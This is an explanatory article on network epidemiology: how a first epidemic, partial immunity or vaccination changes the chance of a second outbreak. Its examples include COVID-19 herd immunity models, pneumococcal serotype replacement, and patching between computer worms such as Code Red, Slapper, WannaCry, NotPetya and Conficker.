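People who live close together also tend to have friends in common, which creates triangles in the network. The effect of triangles on the size of a second outbreak varies between networks, as does their effect on the coexistence threshold. In the Poisson networks of Mann and colleagues, triangles made the second outbreak smaller, even when the second disease always transmitted. One reason is that a triangle uses three edges to connect three people when two would do, so fewer edges are left to connect them to anyone else.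 In the networks with degrees 2, 4 and 6, triangles generally left a larger connected group for the second disease. Mann and colleagues conclude that clustering must help a second wave to spread, which fits these networks but not the Poisson ones.

### The dispute over herd immunity to COVID-19

These differences began to matter in practice in 2020, when governments wanted to know how many people would have to catch COVID-19 before they could lift restrictions without a second wave. The usual formula, 1 − 1/R₀, assumes that immunity is spread evenly, and gives 60% for an R₀ of 2.5.

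Britton, Ball and Trapman (2020) argued in *The disease-induced herd immunity level for Covid-19 is substantially lower* that the true figure could be much smaller because people differ in how many others they meet. Their model had six age groups, with contact rates from a survey. In each group, half the people had average social activity, a quarter had half as many contacts and a quarter had twice as many. They simulated an epidemic under restrictions that cut everyone's contacts by the same proportion, then removed the restrictions and introduced the disease again. The smallest first wave that prevented a second one infected 43% of the population.

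Most of the reduction from 60% to 43% came from differences in activity. With age groups alone the figure was 56%, and with activity levels alone it was 46%. When 43% of the population had caught the disease, 78% of the most active teenagers had caught it, but only 15% of the least active people over 60 had. Britton and colleagues called the 43% an illustration, not a best estimate, and their choice of activity levels "very arbitrary".

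Their result depends on restrictions affecting all contacts equally. Di Lauro, Berthouze and colleagues (2021), in *The Impact of Contact Structure and Mixing on Control Measures*, found a similar reduction when they modelled a lockdown this way. But real lockdowns cut contacts outside the home far more than contacts within it, and some people with many contacts, such as health workers and delivery drivers, have to keep working. If a lockdown shields the best-connected people, the first wave misses them and the second can be larger. So the protection left by a first wave depends on the contact network during that wave, as well as on how many people caught the disease.

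Hiraoka and colleagues raised a different objection, that models like Britton's leave out localisation, the clumping of immune people in the network. In such a model, people keep their level of activity but have no fixed contacts. Susceptible and immune people with the same activity level are equally likely to meet an immune person, so immune people never form a clump. In the two-class network, this is like letting everyone swap contacts after the epidemic while keeping the same number. The 40% who are immune are then scattered, and no second disease can spread. If people keep their original contacts, a disease with a transmissibility above 0.88 can still spread.

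To see how much this might matter in a real population, Hiraoka and colleagues built two models from the same data on ages and contacts in Finland, with an R₀ of 3. In the model without fixed contacts, the population reached herd immunity when 54.1% of people had been infected, ranging from 10.4% of those over 75 to 73.6% of those aged 25 to 29. The other model was a network of 20,000 people with fixed contacts. The researchers ran an epidemic until the network met the same condition for herd immunity, stopped all transmission, let everyone recover and then infected one susceptible person.

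The disease could still spread. Second outbreaks that grew to a significant size infected, on average, a further 2.8% of the population when contacts did not depend on geography, and up to 13.8% when contacts were mostly local. The simulation excluded introductions that died out before reaching that size, so these figures show how large a second outbreak would be, not how likely it is.

The lower figure is also less certain than the higher one. In simulations without geography, the second outbreak shrank as the population grew, and Hiraoka and colleagues accept that it might disappear in an infinitely large population. In the most strongly local networks, the second outbreak grew with the population. Their evidence that the usual models overstate protection is therefore much stronger for populations whose contacts are local.

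### When the hubs change

Britton's model and Hiraoka's both assume that sociable people stay sociable. In 2021, Tkachenko and colleagues responded to the claims about uneven contact by arguing that such protection is only temporary. Suppose that, some time after the epidemic in the two-class network, everybody's number of contacts changes but the average stays the same. Suppose also that who is a hub now is unrelated to who was one during the epidemic. The same 40% are immune, but they are now a random sample with respect to contacts, and the threshold falls from 0.88 to 0.33. A disease with T = 0.4, as in the first epidemic, could then cause another one.

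New hubs can also appear as one generation replaces another. Ferdinandy, Mones and colleagues (2015), in *HIV Competition Dynamics over Sexual Networks*, simulated two strains of HIV among 10,000 men and 10,000 women whose relationships formed and ended over time. The odds of infection rose about twelvefold for every tenfold increase in a person's preferred number of partners, and the first strain clearly depleted the hubs. A second strain that was no more transmissible then spread very slowly or died out.

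The missing hubs were not the main reason the second strain did poorly. In another set of simulations, the researchers replaced everyone who died of AIDS with an uninfected person who preferred the same number of partners. This kept the hubs in the network, but the second strain did hardly any better. It did much better when both strains could live in the same person without hindering each other. HIV differs from the diseases in Newman's model because infected people stay infectious for years. Still, the result is a reason not to assume that an epidemic has greatly changed a network's vulnerability just because the hubs are visibly depleted.

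### Outbreaks that end before they reach everyone

The rule that the same disease cannot immediately return holds for a large, well-mixed network. In a population of loosely connected groups, an outbreak can end because it happened not to spread from one group to the next.

An epidemic can protect less than immunising as many people at random if it stays in one part of the population. Suppose ten islands have 1,000 people each and no travel between them, and a disease has an R₀ of 2. By the standard formulas that Ueki and colleagues give for a single well-mixed population, an outbreak that takes hold on one island infects about 797 people there. The other nine islands remain as vulnerable as they were. If the disease later arrives on an island picked at random, it infects an average of 359 people, compared with 398 without the earlier outbreak. Both averages include the many introductions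 that die out at once. If 797 people spread evenly over all ten islands had been immune instead, the average would have been 314. Random immunity reduces the expected number of infections by about twice as much, because it makes an outbreak both less likely and smaller wherever the disease arrives.

Random immunity has a further advantage when some people travel between islands. Smaller outbreaks produce fewer infected travellers, and each traveller meets fewer susceptible people on arrival. Ueki and colleagues simulated such populations in groups of 50 people, with five patterns of connection between groups, including grids, rings with a few long-distance links and random networks. In all five, random immunity protected more than the same amount of immunity from an earlier outbreak.

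The result reversed in a population with groups of only five people, where a few groups had very many connections. There the earlier outbreak protected more than random immunity, as in the two-class network. To find the cause, Ueki and colleagues adjusted the connections so that people in every group were equally likely to catch the disease. Random immunity then protected more again, even in networks where some nodes had far more connections than others. The reversal seems to depend on variation in how easily people catch a disease, not in how many others they infect.

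Hubs are normally both easy to infect and likely to infect others, because a contact can carry infection either way. But a computer that downloads files from hundreds of others and sends none is easy to infect and harmless to its neighbours. One that only sends files is hard to infect but can infect the computers that receive them. An epidemic quickly reaches computers that only download, but removing them does little to slow the next epidemic.

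## What if immunity is partial, or the pathogen changes?

Newman assumes that anyone who recovers from the first disease is completely immune to the second. Measles gives nearly complete immunity, but people can catch influenza again within a few years because their antibodies fade and the virus changes. In *The Impact of Past Epidemics on Future Disease Dynamics*, Bansal and Meyers (2009) extended the network calculation to partial immunity.

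Partial immunity can take two forms. If it is all-or-nothing, some of the people who caught the first disease have full protection and the rest have none. If it is leaky, all of them have some protection, but any of them can still fall ill. A patch that installed properly on only half the machines would be all-or-nothing, whereas a filter that blocked half the attacks on every machine would be leaky.

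### Full protection for some, or some protection for all

Bansal and Meyers use α for the share of immunity people have lost by the time the second disease arrives, so immunity is complete at α = 0 and gone at α = 1.

In the all-or-nothing model, a fraction α of those who caught the first disease become fully susceptible again and rejoin the residual network, while the rest stay out of it. In the leaky model, nobody leaves the network, but α multiplies both a previously infected person's chance of catching the second disease from a contact and their chance of passing it on. The second disease therefore has transmissibility T₂ between two people who escaped the first disease, αT₂ if one of them caught it, and α²T₂ if both did.

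The leaky and all-or-nothing models agree when immunity is complete or absent. Bansal and Meyers compared them between those extremes on three networks with a mean degree of 10, listed here from least to most uneven: Poisson, exponential, and power-law. The first disease had a transmissibility of 0.15. With half of the immunity lost, leaky immunity protected the population more against a weakly transmissible second disease, while all-or-nothing immunity protected it more against a highly transmissible one.

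Leaky immunity protects poorly against a highly transmissible disease because people are exposed to it repeatedly. Suppose T₂ is 0.3, α is one half, and someone who had the first disease now has a single infectious contact who never had the first disease. Their risk of catching the second disease is 15% under either model. With ten such contacts, the risk is 49% if immunity is all-or-nothing, since half of these people cannot catch the second disease however often they are exposed, and 80% if immunity is leaky. Leaky immunity therefore goes mostly to the people it helps least, because those with many contacts are the most likely to have caught the first disease.

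When the second disease is weak, few people are exposed to it twice, so repeated exposure hardly matters. Leaky immunity then limits spread more than all-or-nothing immunity because a previously infected person is both harder to infect and less infectious. A route through one such person is half as likely to transmit the disease if immunity is all-or-nothing, and a quarter as likely if it is leaky.

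This advantage depends on what counts as an equal amount of immunity. Ball and colleagues point out that if leaky immunity reduces only the chance of catching the disease, all-or-nothing immunity always leads to the smaller second epidemic. They also proved that the epidemic threshold is the same in both models if the factors by which leaky immunity reduces susceptibility and infectiousness multiply to α, for example if each is about 0.71 when α is one half. So leaky protection is better against weak diseases only if it also makes people sufficiently less infectious.

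Bansal and Meyers also varied α while holding the second disease's transmissibility at 0.3. Leaky immunity protected less than all-or-nothing immunity except when very little immunity had been lost. In the power-law network it protected less at every intermediate level, perhaps because the people with immunity there had so many contacts. Quarantine is like all-or-nothing immunity because it takes some people out of the network entirely, while masks are like leaky immunity because they make each contact less risky. Bansal and Meyers therefore expect quarantine to have the greater advantage when a disease is highly transmissible.

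### Keeping track of who infected whom

To make the calculation manageable, Bansal and Meyers in effect reconnected the network at random between the two epidemics. In the all-or-nothing model, everyone susceptible to the second disease kept the correct number of susceptible contacts, but not the same ones. Ball and colleagues showed that this loses important structure. The people who caught the first disease form a connected group, because each caught it from another member, and random reconnection can break that group up.

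Their own method keeps the group together. It follows the second epidemic outward from its first case and sorts the people it reaches into three types:

- Type 1 caught the first disease, and would have done so even without the person who has now exposed them to the second.
- Type 2 caught the first disease, but only through that person.
- Type 3 escaped the first disease.

The table uses the Poisson network with mean degree 3 from the earlier sections, after a first disease with T = 0.4. For each type, it gives the average number of contacts, excluding the person who passed on the second disease.

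| Person reached | Type 1 contacts | Type 2 contacts | Type 3 contacts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Type 1 | 1.76 | 0.82 | 1.24 |
| Type 2 | 0.56 | 0.82 | 1.24 |
| Type 3 | 0.56 | 0 | 2.06 |

Someone who escaped the first disease has on average 0.56 contacts who caught it, while a type 1 person has 2.58. Multiplying each entry in the table by the relevant probability of transmission gives the average number of new cases of each type. The number of cases soon grows or shrinks by a constant factor each generation. This factor, the dominant eigenvalue of the resulting table, is the second epidemic's reproduction number.

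The method also gives the probability of a large second epidemic and the share of the population it infects. Ball and colleagues describe the results as exact in the limit of a very large network, although they proved them for a branching tree and gave only an informal argument for extending them to the network. Simulations support that argument. With only 500 people, the average size of a large second epidemic was within 0.6 percentage points of the prediction.

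How much the reconnection matters depends on the network. Ball and colleagues found the approximation reasonable where everyone has three contacts. They then built a network to show the approximation at its worst. In it, eleven twelfths of the people have one contact, the rest (the hubs) have eleven, and an infected person always infects their susceptible contacts. The first epidemic infects about 54% of the population. Nearly everyone who escapes is in an isolated pair, two people whose only contact is each other, so they don't affect a later epidemic. Random reconnection attaches them to the hubs as dead ends, which makes the network look safer than it is. Under the approximation, the disease can return once about 38% of those infected have lost their immunity, but the true figure is about 20%.

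Bansal and Meyers used a different approximation for leaky immunity, and Ball and colleagues found an error in the formulas behind it. If a disease always transmits, nobody who escaped it can have a neighbour who caught it, but the formulas allow for such neighbours. The broader finding still holds after these corrections. When leaky immunity halves both susceptibility and infectiousness, it also does better at low transmissibility and worse at high in the exact calculation.

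Ball and colleagues also calculated the size of a large second epidemic on four networks with mean degree 10. Transmissibility was 0.15 in the first epidemic and 0.3 in the second. They assumed that half of the immunity had been lost, and set the leaky reductions so that both models had the same threshold. The last two columns of the table show their results, and the other two columns of percentages follow from Newman's equations.

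| Network | Infected by the first disease | Infected by the second if nobody were immune | Infected by the second, all-or-nothing immunity | Infected by the second, leaky immunity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ten contacts each | 55% | 97% | 63% | 84% |
| Poisson | 58% | 94% | 57% | 80% |
| Exponential | 56% | 79% | 41% | 65% |
| Power law with very large hubs rare | 47% | 66% | 33% | 53% |

Second epidemics are smaller on the more uneven networks. These networks contain many people with very few contacts, whom even a highly transmissible disease often misses. This explains the pattern better than the greater first epidemic to which Ball and colleagues attribute it, because the first disease spreads faster at the start on uneven networks but doesn't infect more people in the end, and it infects the fewest on the power-law network. The third column shows the same pattern with no immunity.

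### How far must a pathogen change to return?

A disease that has just caused an epidemic can return if people lose enough of their immunity, if the pathogen changes so that their immune systems no longer recognise it, or if it becomes more transmissible. The first two changes have the same effect in these models because both raise α. When changes occur together, each can be smaller and still allow the disease to return.

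For the Poisson network with mean degree 3, the method of Ball and colleagues gives the following thresholds after a first disease with T = 0.4.

| Share of those infected who are susceptible again | Transmissibility needed for a second epidemic | Compared with the first disease |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.486 | 21% higher |
| 25% | 0.461 | 15% higher |
| 50% | 0.424 | 6% higher |
| 64% | 0.400 | The same |
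| All | 0.333 | 17% lower |

The original disease can therefore return unchanged only if about 64% of the people it infected become susceptible again. Just before that point, only about 11% of the population is still immune, whereas random vaccination would have to reach 17% to keep the disease out. As the previous section explained, if immunity were complete, immunity from infection and the same amount of random vaccination would protect a Poisson network equally well. Immunity from infection protects better once it is partly lost, because the people still immune have more contacts than average but are less tightly grouped than before.

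The same table covers leaky immunity. If previous infection halves both susceptibility and infectiousness, the combined factor is a quarter, so the threshold is 0.461.

Bansal and Meyers drew a similar boundary for their larger networks, and found that a pathogen needs less immune escape to return to a power-law network than to a Poisson one. When too little immunity has been lost for the original strain to return, a more transmissible strain may still spread, so past epidemics can favour the evolution of greater transmissibility. Some epidemiologists think more infectious pathogens also tend to be more harmful. If they are right, immunity could indirectly make a disease more severe, although Bansal and Meyers didn't test this with their model.

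Every infection is a chance for a new variant to arise. In the Poisson example, a first disease with T = 0.549 infects two thirds of the population, about twice as many people as one with T = 0.4, and so creates about twice as many such chances. But it also leaves the people it missed too scattered to sustain any later disease that cannot infect immune people. A small first epidemic leaves plenty of hosts but may not produce a variant that can infect them. Bansal and Meyers call this a trade-off for the pathogen, and it is most severe for variants that are more transmissible but do not escape immunity. A variant that escapes immunity completely can reinfect everyone the first epidemic infected, including the hubs.

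### When vaccines changed which bacteria children carry

Pneumococcus (*Streptococcus pneumoniae*) is a bacterium that lives in the noses and throats of many young children, usually without making them ill, which is called carriage. Occasionally the bacteria get into the blood or the fluid around the brain and cause invasive disease, which can be fatal. The more than 100 types of pneumococcus differ in the sugar capsule around the cell. The first conjugate vaccine for children covered seven types, and a later one added six more. Immunity here comes mostly from vaccination rather than an earlier epidemic, but the population is still immune to some types and not others.

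France introduced the seven-type vaccine from 2003 and the 13-type vaccine in 2010. In *Quantifying the mechanisms of vaccine-induced serotype replacement in Streptococcus pneumoniae*, Assad, La and colleagues (2026) analysed samples taken between 2002 and 2023 from 12,144 children aged two or under with ear infections. Over that period, 62% of the children carried pneumococcus, and the rate stayed fairly stable. The original seven types declined sharply, and types outside both vaccines took their place. The six added types first increased, then declined after the 13-type vaccine was introduced. Meanwhile, invasive disease in people under 18 fell by about 40%, from 4.8 to 2.86 cases per 100,000.

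Carriage changed in much the same way in Britain. *Changes in carriage and serotype diversity of Streptococcus pneumoniae* (Cleary, Anderson and colleagues, 2025) is based on 7,686 swabs collected from children under five in Southampton between 2006 and 2023. Carriage was 28% before the 13-type vaccine, 35% in the first two years after its introduction and 39% after that, but the differences were not statistically significant. The seven original types once made up more than half of the pneumococci found, but by 2022–23, 94% were types outside the 13-type vaccine.

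Vaccination therefore hardly reduced the number of children who carried the bacterium, but it greatly changed which types they carried. Disease still fell because the vaccine targeted the types that caused the most invasive disease, and the types that replaced them were, on average, less likely to become invasive. The amount of disease a type causes is roughly proportional to its carriage multiplied by its invasiveness. If carriage in France was constant, a 40% fall in disease means that the average carried strain became about 40% less likely to cause it.

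That benefit varied in size. *Predicting the Epidemiological Effects in the United Kingdom* puts the incidence of invasive disease at 14.8 per 100,000 before the conjugate vaccines, 10.1 in 2010 and 9.4 in 2019–20. It also gives the approximate share due to vaccine types at each stage, so the direct gain can be separated from the replacement.

| Period | Change in disease from the vaccine's types | Change in disease from all other types | Net change |
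|---|---|---|---|
| Seven-type vaccine, up to 2010 | −6.0 | +1.3 | −4.7 |
| 13-type vaccine, 2010 to 2019–20 | −4.1 | +3.4 | −0.7 |

Disease from types not covered by the vaccine cancelled about a fifth of the gain from the first vaccine and more than four fifths of the gain from the second. These figures are rough, and vaccination did not cause every change in disease over those years. Still, judging the second vaccine only by the types it covers would be very misleading.

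The replacements were mostly existing variants that the vaccines had given room to expand. Assad and colleagues sequenced 2,401 of the French bacteria and sorted them into 95 lineages, or groups of close relatives. One lineage can include bacteria with several different capsules. When a vaccine removes a type, a different lineage may take over, or the same lineage may persist through members with a capsule that the vaccine does not cover. The researchers modelled each possibility separately and looked for the mixture that best matched the observed changes in carriage. In that mixture, persistence of the same lineage accounted for 82% of the changes. Several of the successful combinations of lineage and capsule had been present at low levels before vaccination.

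In one lineage this happened twice. It consisted mainly of types 19A and 19F before vaccination, and grew as 19A spread under the first vaccine, which did not cover that type. The lineage declined rapidly after the second vaccine, which did cover 19A. It then recovered almost to its original level with another capsule, 24F, which neither vaccine covers. The 24F version resists several antibiotics and has become a major cause of invasive disease, so a replacement is not always milder.

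Results elsewhere vary by country and age group. A Swiss study, *Serotype epidemiology and case-fatality risk of invasive pneumococcal disease*, cites a 21% fall in invasive disease across Denmark's population after the 13-type vaccine, but no change among older adults in Sweden or Finland between 2010 and 2019. *Invasive pneumococcal disease in 2024*, from Denmark's Statens Serum Institut, credits vaccination with a marked decline among children under two. In New Zealand, PHF Science's *Invasive pneumococcal disease rates remain elevated despite stable overall numbers in 2025* (2026) attributes a rise in that age group mostly to types the 13-type vaccine does not cover.

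Types that a vaccine covers can also come back. Van der Linden, Pletz and Itzek (2026), in *Surveillance of invasive pneumococcal disease in Germany*, report a surge in the 13 vaccine types as cases rose again after the COVID-19 pandemic. In England, *Pneumococcal disease cases caused by strains covered by Prevenar 13 vaccine* shows more such cases in children under two partway through the 2025–26 season than a year earlier, though fewer than in any of the three seasons before that. *Pneumococcal disease infections caused by serotypes not in Prevenar 13 vaccine* shows little change in cases caused by other types in the same age group.

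Health authorities have responded with vaccines that cover more types. Denmark began switching to a 15-type vaccine in November 2025, and a 20-type vaccine is also available. But replacement does not follow every vaccine. When vaccination reduced type b of *Haemophilus influenzae*, another bacterium of the nose and throat, no distinct lineage expanded to replace it. Assad and colleagues suggest this may be because *H. influenzae* exchanges genes so freely that it hardly forms stable lineages.

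## How many vulnerable machines did patching leave between past computer worms?

Unlike the first disease in Newman's model, a computer worm does not immunise the machines it infects. Someone has to install the patch, and they can do so whether or not the worm has reached the machine. Which machines remain vulnerable to the next worm therefore depends mostly on how their owners react.

### Code Red in 2001

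On 26 June 2001 Microsoft released a patch for a fault in its web server software. Code Red began exploiting the fault 16 days later but spread slowly at first because every infected machine tried the same list of addresses. On 19 July a version that tried random addresses infected more than 359,000 machines in under 14 hours. Moore, Shannon and Brown, in *Code-Red*, counted the infected machines by recording their attempts to connect to unused addresses.

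Restarting an infected machine removed Code Red from its memory but did not fix the vulnerability. On 19 July the worm was so active that it infected many machines while their owners were installing the patch. It was programmed to stop spreading at midnight and could start again on 1 August, so administrators had 12 days to prepare for a second outbreak that the news media had widely predicted.

Each day from 24 July, Moore and colleagues probed 10,000 of the addresses that Code Red had infected. The patched share of the machines that responded rose by about 1.5 percentage points a day, reaching only 32% when the worm returned on 1 August. It then rose to 64%.

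The second outbreak infected about 275,000 machines in its first day, 23% fewer than the first. Moore and colleagues think patching probably explains the difference. The comparison is rough because the second outbreak had a full day to spread, while the first ended sooner, when it was still growing.

Patching a third of the machines achieved so little because the worm tried addresses at random, which made every vulnerable machine equally easy to reach. With no highly connected hubs and no clusters of immune machines, the simple formula for herd immunity, 1 − 1/R₀, applies. In the growth curve that Moore and colleagues compared with their data, each infected machine at first compromises about 1.6 others an hour. If a machine stayed infected for ten hours, R₀ would be 16, and owners would have had to patch about 94% of the vulnerable machines to prevent an outbreak. With 32% patched, each infected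 machine could still infect about 11 others, and with 64% patched, about six.

On 4 August an unrelated worm, CodeRedII, began to exploit the same fault in the same population of machines. Moore and colleagues could not count its victims separately, because its probes looked like Code Red's in their data. Unlike Code Red, CodeRedII sent only one probe in eight to a completely random address. It sent the rest to addresses that began with the same one or two numbers as the infected machine's own. Such addresses often belong to one organisation or internet provider, so CodeRedII could spread quickly wherever unpatched machines were concentrated, even if most owners elsewhere had installed the patch.

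The unpatched machines were concentrated in some countries. By 14 August, owners had patched 66% of the infected machines in the United Kingdom and 60% in the United States, but only 20% in Korea and 13% in China. They had patched 81% of those at addresses ending in .edu, mostly American universities. Moore and colleagues blamed poor communication with countries where English is not the main language. That can't be the whole explanation, since Australia (37%) did worse than Germany (56%) and the Netherlands (46%).

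The number of infected machines also rose at about eight each morning, local time, and fell in the evening. Web servers normally run all night, so Moore and colleagues suspected that many of the infected machines were office desktops whose users didn't know they were running a web server and so had no reason to patch it. Many others were on home connections. The machines left for the next worm were not a random sample of those Code Red had found.

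### Two bursts of patching around Slapper

The Code Red survey began only after the worm had struck. In *Security holes... Who cares?*, Rescorla (2003) followed the same 891 servers from the announcement of a fault in OpenSSL, free software that encrypts web traffic, until after a worm arrived. The worm, Slapper, appeared on 13 September 2002, 45 days after the fix. Twice a day, Rescorla sent each server a message one byte too long, which a repaired server would reject and a vulnerable one would accept without harm.

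Over the first four weeks, the percentage of servers still vulnerable roughly followed the curve

V(t) = 60 + 36e^(−0.11t),

with t in days. The second term halves about every six days. If all administrators had been equally likely to patch on any given day, the whole curve would have fallen towards zero. Instead it flattened at about 60%, because most of those who were going to act had already done so.

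Almost 60% of the servers were still vulnerable when Slapper arrived. News of the worm set off another burst of patching, which levelled off with about a third still vulnerable. Rescorla inferred that roughly a third of administrators patch when they hear of a fault, a third wait until someone exploits it, and a third do nothing. He warned that this was a single case, but Donelan (2004) described a similar "40/40 rule" on a mailing list for network operators: about 40% of vulnerable machines get the patch before an exploit appears and about 40% afterwards, however much publicity there is.

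So news of a worm can lead people to patch machines it never infected, and Slapper could have reduced the number of vulnerable machines by much more than the number it infected.

Administrators who had kept their software up to date were more likely to patch. In the first four weeks, they fixed about 70% of the servers that had been running the latest stable version of OpenSSL, 30 to 40% of those a few releases behind, and none of those running the oldest versions. Patching also varied with the number of servers in a network. After 27 days, 71% of servers were still vulnerable in address blocks with fewer than five of the surveyed servers, compared with 15% at one large hosting company. Another company fixed none of its servers before Slapper and all of them afterwards. Immunity was therefore clustered, as it is after an epidemic, but by owner rather than along the path of the infection.

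Rescorla also found that only five servers consistently appeared to have used the easiest defence, which was to change one line in a configuration file. This would have switched off the obsolete feature containing the fault, with little downside. Many of the vendors' warnings did not make clear that only this feature was at risk.

On some servers, patching also changed which attacks worked. The first corrected version of OpenSSL prevented attackers from taking over the machine, but it contained checks that shut the program down when it received certain invalid data, so anyone could crash it. A better version followed ten days later. At the end of the study, 14% of the servers still reported running the first one.

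### WannaCry and NotPetya in 2017

In March 2017 Microsoft patched a fault in the way Windows computers share files. Two months later WannaCry, a worm that encrypted files and demanded a ransom, used the fault to spread around the world. NotPetya used the same fault on 27 June. The US government attributed NotPetya to the Russian military, according to *Petya Ransomware* (2017), an alert from its cybersecurity agency, CISA.

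Data on patching between WannaCry and NotPetya come mostly from the antivirus company Avast, which could scan its customers' computers and networks. Avast's *WannaCry update* estimated that about 15% of users had not installed the patch against the EternalBlue exploit in the days around the outbreak. Avast's *Petya-based ransomware using EternalBlue to infect computers around the world* (2017) reported that scans in the week before NotPetya found 38 million computers still without it. Because the May figure is a percentage and the June figure is a count, we can't tell how many people patched in between, but WannaCry clearly had not come close to using up the vulnerable machines.

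Again, the vulnerable machines were not a random sample. Colon reports in *Windows 7 Computers Impacted Most By WannaCry, Experts Say* that the security company Kaspersky found that 98% of the machines WannaCry infected ran Windows 7. At the time, about 53% of Windows computers ran that version, according to Computerworld, and 29% ran the newer Windows 10. Part of the difference came from the attackers, who had aimed their code at Windows 7 because it was the most common version. But Avast's list of the systems most targeted at the time of NotPetya was also skewed towards Windows 7, with that version at 78% and Windows 10 at only 6%.

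NotPetya could infect patched machines as well as unpatched ones. Microsoft (2017) explained that it first got in through the update service of an accounting program popular in Ukraine. From there it used the file-sharing fault on machines without the patch, and where that failed it could use stolen login details. US-CERT, the US government's computer emergency team, found that NotPetya installed a modified version of a known tool to steal passwords. It then ran itself on other machines through an ordinary administrators' program. According to ISACA's *Petya/NotPetya*, this method works even if the target has every patch.

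Suppose a company has 1,000 computers and has patched all but ten. WannaCry could infect at most those ten. If one of them stored an administrator's password, NotPetya could use it to reach the other 990. A 99% patch rate that gave excellent protection against WannaCry might therefore give very little against NotPetya.

NotPetya nevertheless hit far fewer machines. International Business Times' *EternalBlue Exploit* puts WannaCry's victims at more than one million machines in 153 countries and NotPetya's at 12,500 or more in over 60. At least 38 million computers were still unpatched, so a shortage of vulnerable machines cannot explain the difference. NotPetya entered mainly through one country's accounting software and searched for more machines on the networks it was already in.

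Some machines remained vulnerable to the exploit after both worms. Pindrop reported that by 12 July 2017, a free scanner written by Elad Erez, a director at the security company Imperva, had found more than 50,000 of them in scans of over eight million addresses. People who choose to run such a scanner are probably more careful than average. The following year, the antivirus company Avira described unpatched computers caught in an endless loop of infection, according to SecurityWeek's *EternalBlue-Vulnerable Systems Serially Infected*. These computers behaved like hosts in the SIS model. Five years after the patch, the SANS Internet Storm Center, which monitors attacks, thought thousands of systems exposed to the internet probably still lacked it.

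### Conficker's long survival

Conficker has lasted longer still. It appeared in November 2008, just after Microsoft patched the Windows flaw it exploited, and about a third of machines were still unpatched in January 2009. By then its makers had added other ways to spread, through USB sticks and shared folders with weak passwords. The worm also turned off Windows updates and blocked access to security websites, which made an infected machine harder to patch than an uninfected one.

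Defenders soon took control of the web domains that the Conficker worm's makers used to send it instructions, and the makers later abandoned it. Every infected machine kept trying to contact those domains, which left an unusually complete record of infections. Asghari, Ciere and van Eeten (2015) used this record in *Post-Mortem of a Zombie* to track the worm in 62 countries. Infections peaked around the end of 2010, then fell by about 37% a year in the median country. At that rate, it takes five years to eliminate 90% of infections. Nearly a million machines were still infected six years after the outbreak.

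The peak varied between countries from about 0.01% of broadband subscribers to over 1%. Most of this variation was associated with the general development of a country's computing and communications and with its rate of software piracy. At the same level of development, countries with high piracy had peaks about 5.5 times as high as countries with low piracy. Asghari and colleagues suggest that people with unlicensed copies of Windows often turn off automatic updates because they fear an update will disable their copy. National centres set up to help people clean their computers made no measurable difference. Two North American internet providers told the researchers that some customers ignored repeated warnings, and that others cleaned their machines but were soon reinfected.

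The most telling result comes from GameOver Zeus, a later, separate and more dangerous network of hijacked computers. Of the 1.9 million internet addresses where it appeared over six weeks in 2014, 15% also appeared in the Conficker records. Conficker had infected only a small percentage of internet users, so chance would have produced a much smaller overlap. The true figure is uncertain because several computers can share an address and addresses change hands, but comparing the records day by day still gave 6%. Unlike hosts that an epidemic has made immune, machines that still had Conficker were more likely to have GameOver Zeus, because the same neglect had left them open to both.

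The last count in this series is from 2017, when the security company Trend Micro recorded over 2.5 million Conficker infections, according to CyberScoop's *Conficker worm still spreading despite being nearly 10 years old*. This is the total for the year, not the number of machines infected at one time, so it does not show that the worm had grown.

### How new machines refill the vulnerable population

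Even if every owner patched after an outbreak, the population would not stay immune if people kept connecting vulnerable machines. Births similarly add people who are susceptible to measles, but computer populations can grow much faster than human ones.

Suppose the number of machines, N, grows at rate g, and a share v of the newcomers is vulnerable. In one unit of time about gN machines arrive, of which vgN are vulnerable. The vulnerable share of the whole population, s, then changes at the rate

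ds/dt = g(v − s).

If the share is s₀ just after an outbreak, the solution is

s(t) = v − (v − s₀)e^(−gt).

The share moves from s₀ towards v, quickly at first and then more slowly. In the long run, patching old machines has little effect on the share because new machines outnumber them.

Take a well-mixed population in which R₀ is 3. The first wave infects about 94% of the machines, and we can suppose that owners then patch every one of these, so s₀ = 0.06. Another outbreak is possible once 3s is above 1, which means s above one third. If the population doubles every year, g = ln 2 ≈ 0.693. If all newcomers are vulnerable, v = 1, and the share reaches one third when

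t = ln(0.94/0.667)/0.693 ≈ 0.50 years.

A new outbreak is possible after about six months, even though no machine has lost its immunity, because the population has grown and the immune share has fallen from 94% to two thirds.

| Share of newcomers vulnerable | Time until a new outbreak is possible, if the population doubles every year | The same, if it grows by 10% a year |
|---|---|---|
| All | 6 months | 3.6 years |
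| Half | 17 months | 10 years |
| A third or fewer | Never | Never |

The calculation assumes that a machine has the same number of contacts however large the population grows, which is wrong for a worm like Code Red that tries addresses at random. More of its probes succeed when vulnerable machines occupy more of the available addresses, so its spread depends on the number of vulnerable machines, not their share of the population. In the example, such a worm could return after only about four months.

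The formula also works when new machines replace old ones, if owners retire patched and unpatched machines equally often. The rate g is then the number of new machines per year divided by the size of the population. If none of the new machines is vulnerable, the vulnerable share falls as fast as people replace their machines. Conficker could not infect Windows 7, so it should have declined this way. But in many countries it declined more slowly than the use of Windows XP and Vista, the main versions it could infect, because its remaining hosts belonged to people who replaced their computers less often than average.

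### Patching and exploitation today

The best current data cover flaws that attackers are known to have used, which CISA lists in a public catalogue. Verizon's *2026 Data Breach Investigations Report* (2026) found that organisations completely fixed only 26% of these flaws in 2025, down from 38% the year before. The median time to a complete fix rose from 32 days to 43. CyberScoop reported that these figures come from more than 13,000 organisations. The median organisation had 50% more of these flaws to fix than a year earlier. Attackers now get into victims' systems most often by exploiting a flaw, which is how 31% of the breaches that Verizon studied began.

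A single forgotten machine is enough to stop an organisation from fixing a flaw completely, so it helps to count machines as well. *Inside the 2026 Verizon DBIR* (Abbasi, 2026) describes records from the security company Qualys that count each flaw on each machine as one instance. Four weeks after a flaw entered the catalogue, 35% of its instances were still open in 2025, up from 27% in 2024. The share still open then levelled off at about 9%. This is well below the third that Rescorla found after Slapper, but Qualys's customers pay to have their machines checked, and the records largely exclude the home computers that kept Code Red and Conficker going.

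The same records show that the number of vulnerable machines can rise even as their share falls. Over four years the total number of instances grew from 68.7 million to 527.3 million. The number still open after four weeks rose from 31 million to 184 million, while their share of the total fell from about 45% to 35%. Abbasi concludes that manual patching has reached its limit and that only automation can close the gap. Qualys sells such automation, but the growth in the backlog is large enough to support the conclusion on its own.

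The number of instances grew by 78% in the last of those years, close to the doubling in the example above. The two figures are not directly comparable, because the formula describes new machines with an old flaw, whereas much of the growth in the Qualys records may come from new flaws on old machines. The discovery of a new flaw makes every machine with the affected software vulnerable at once.

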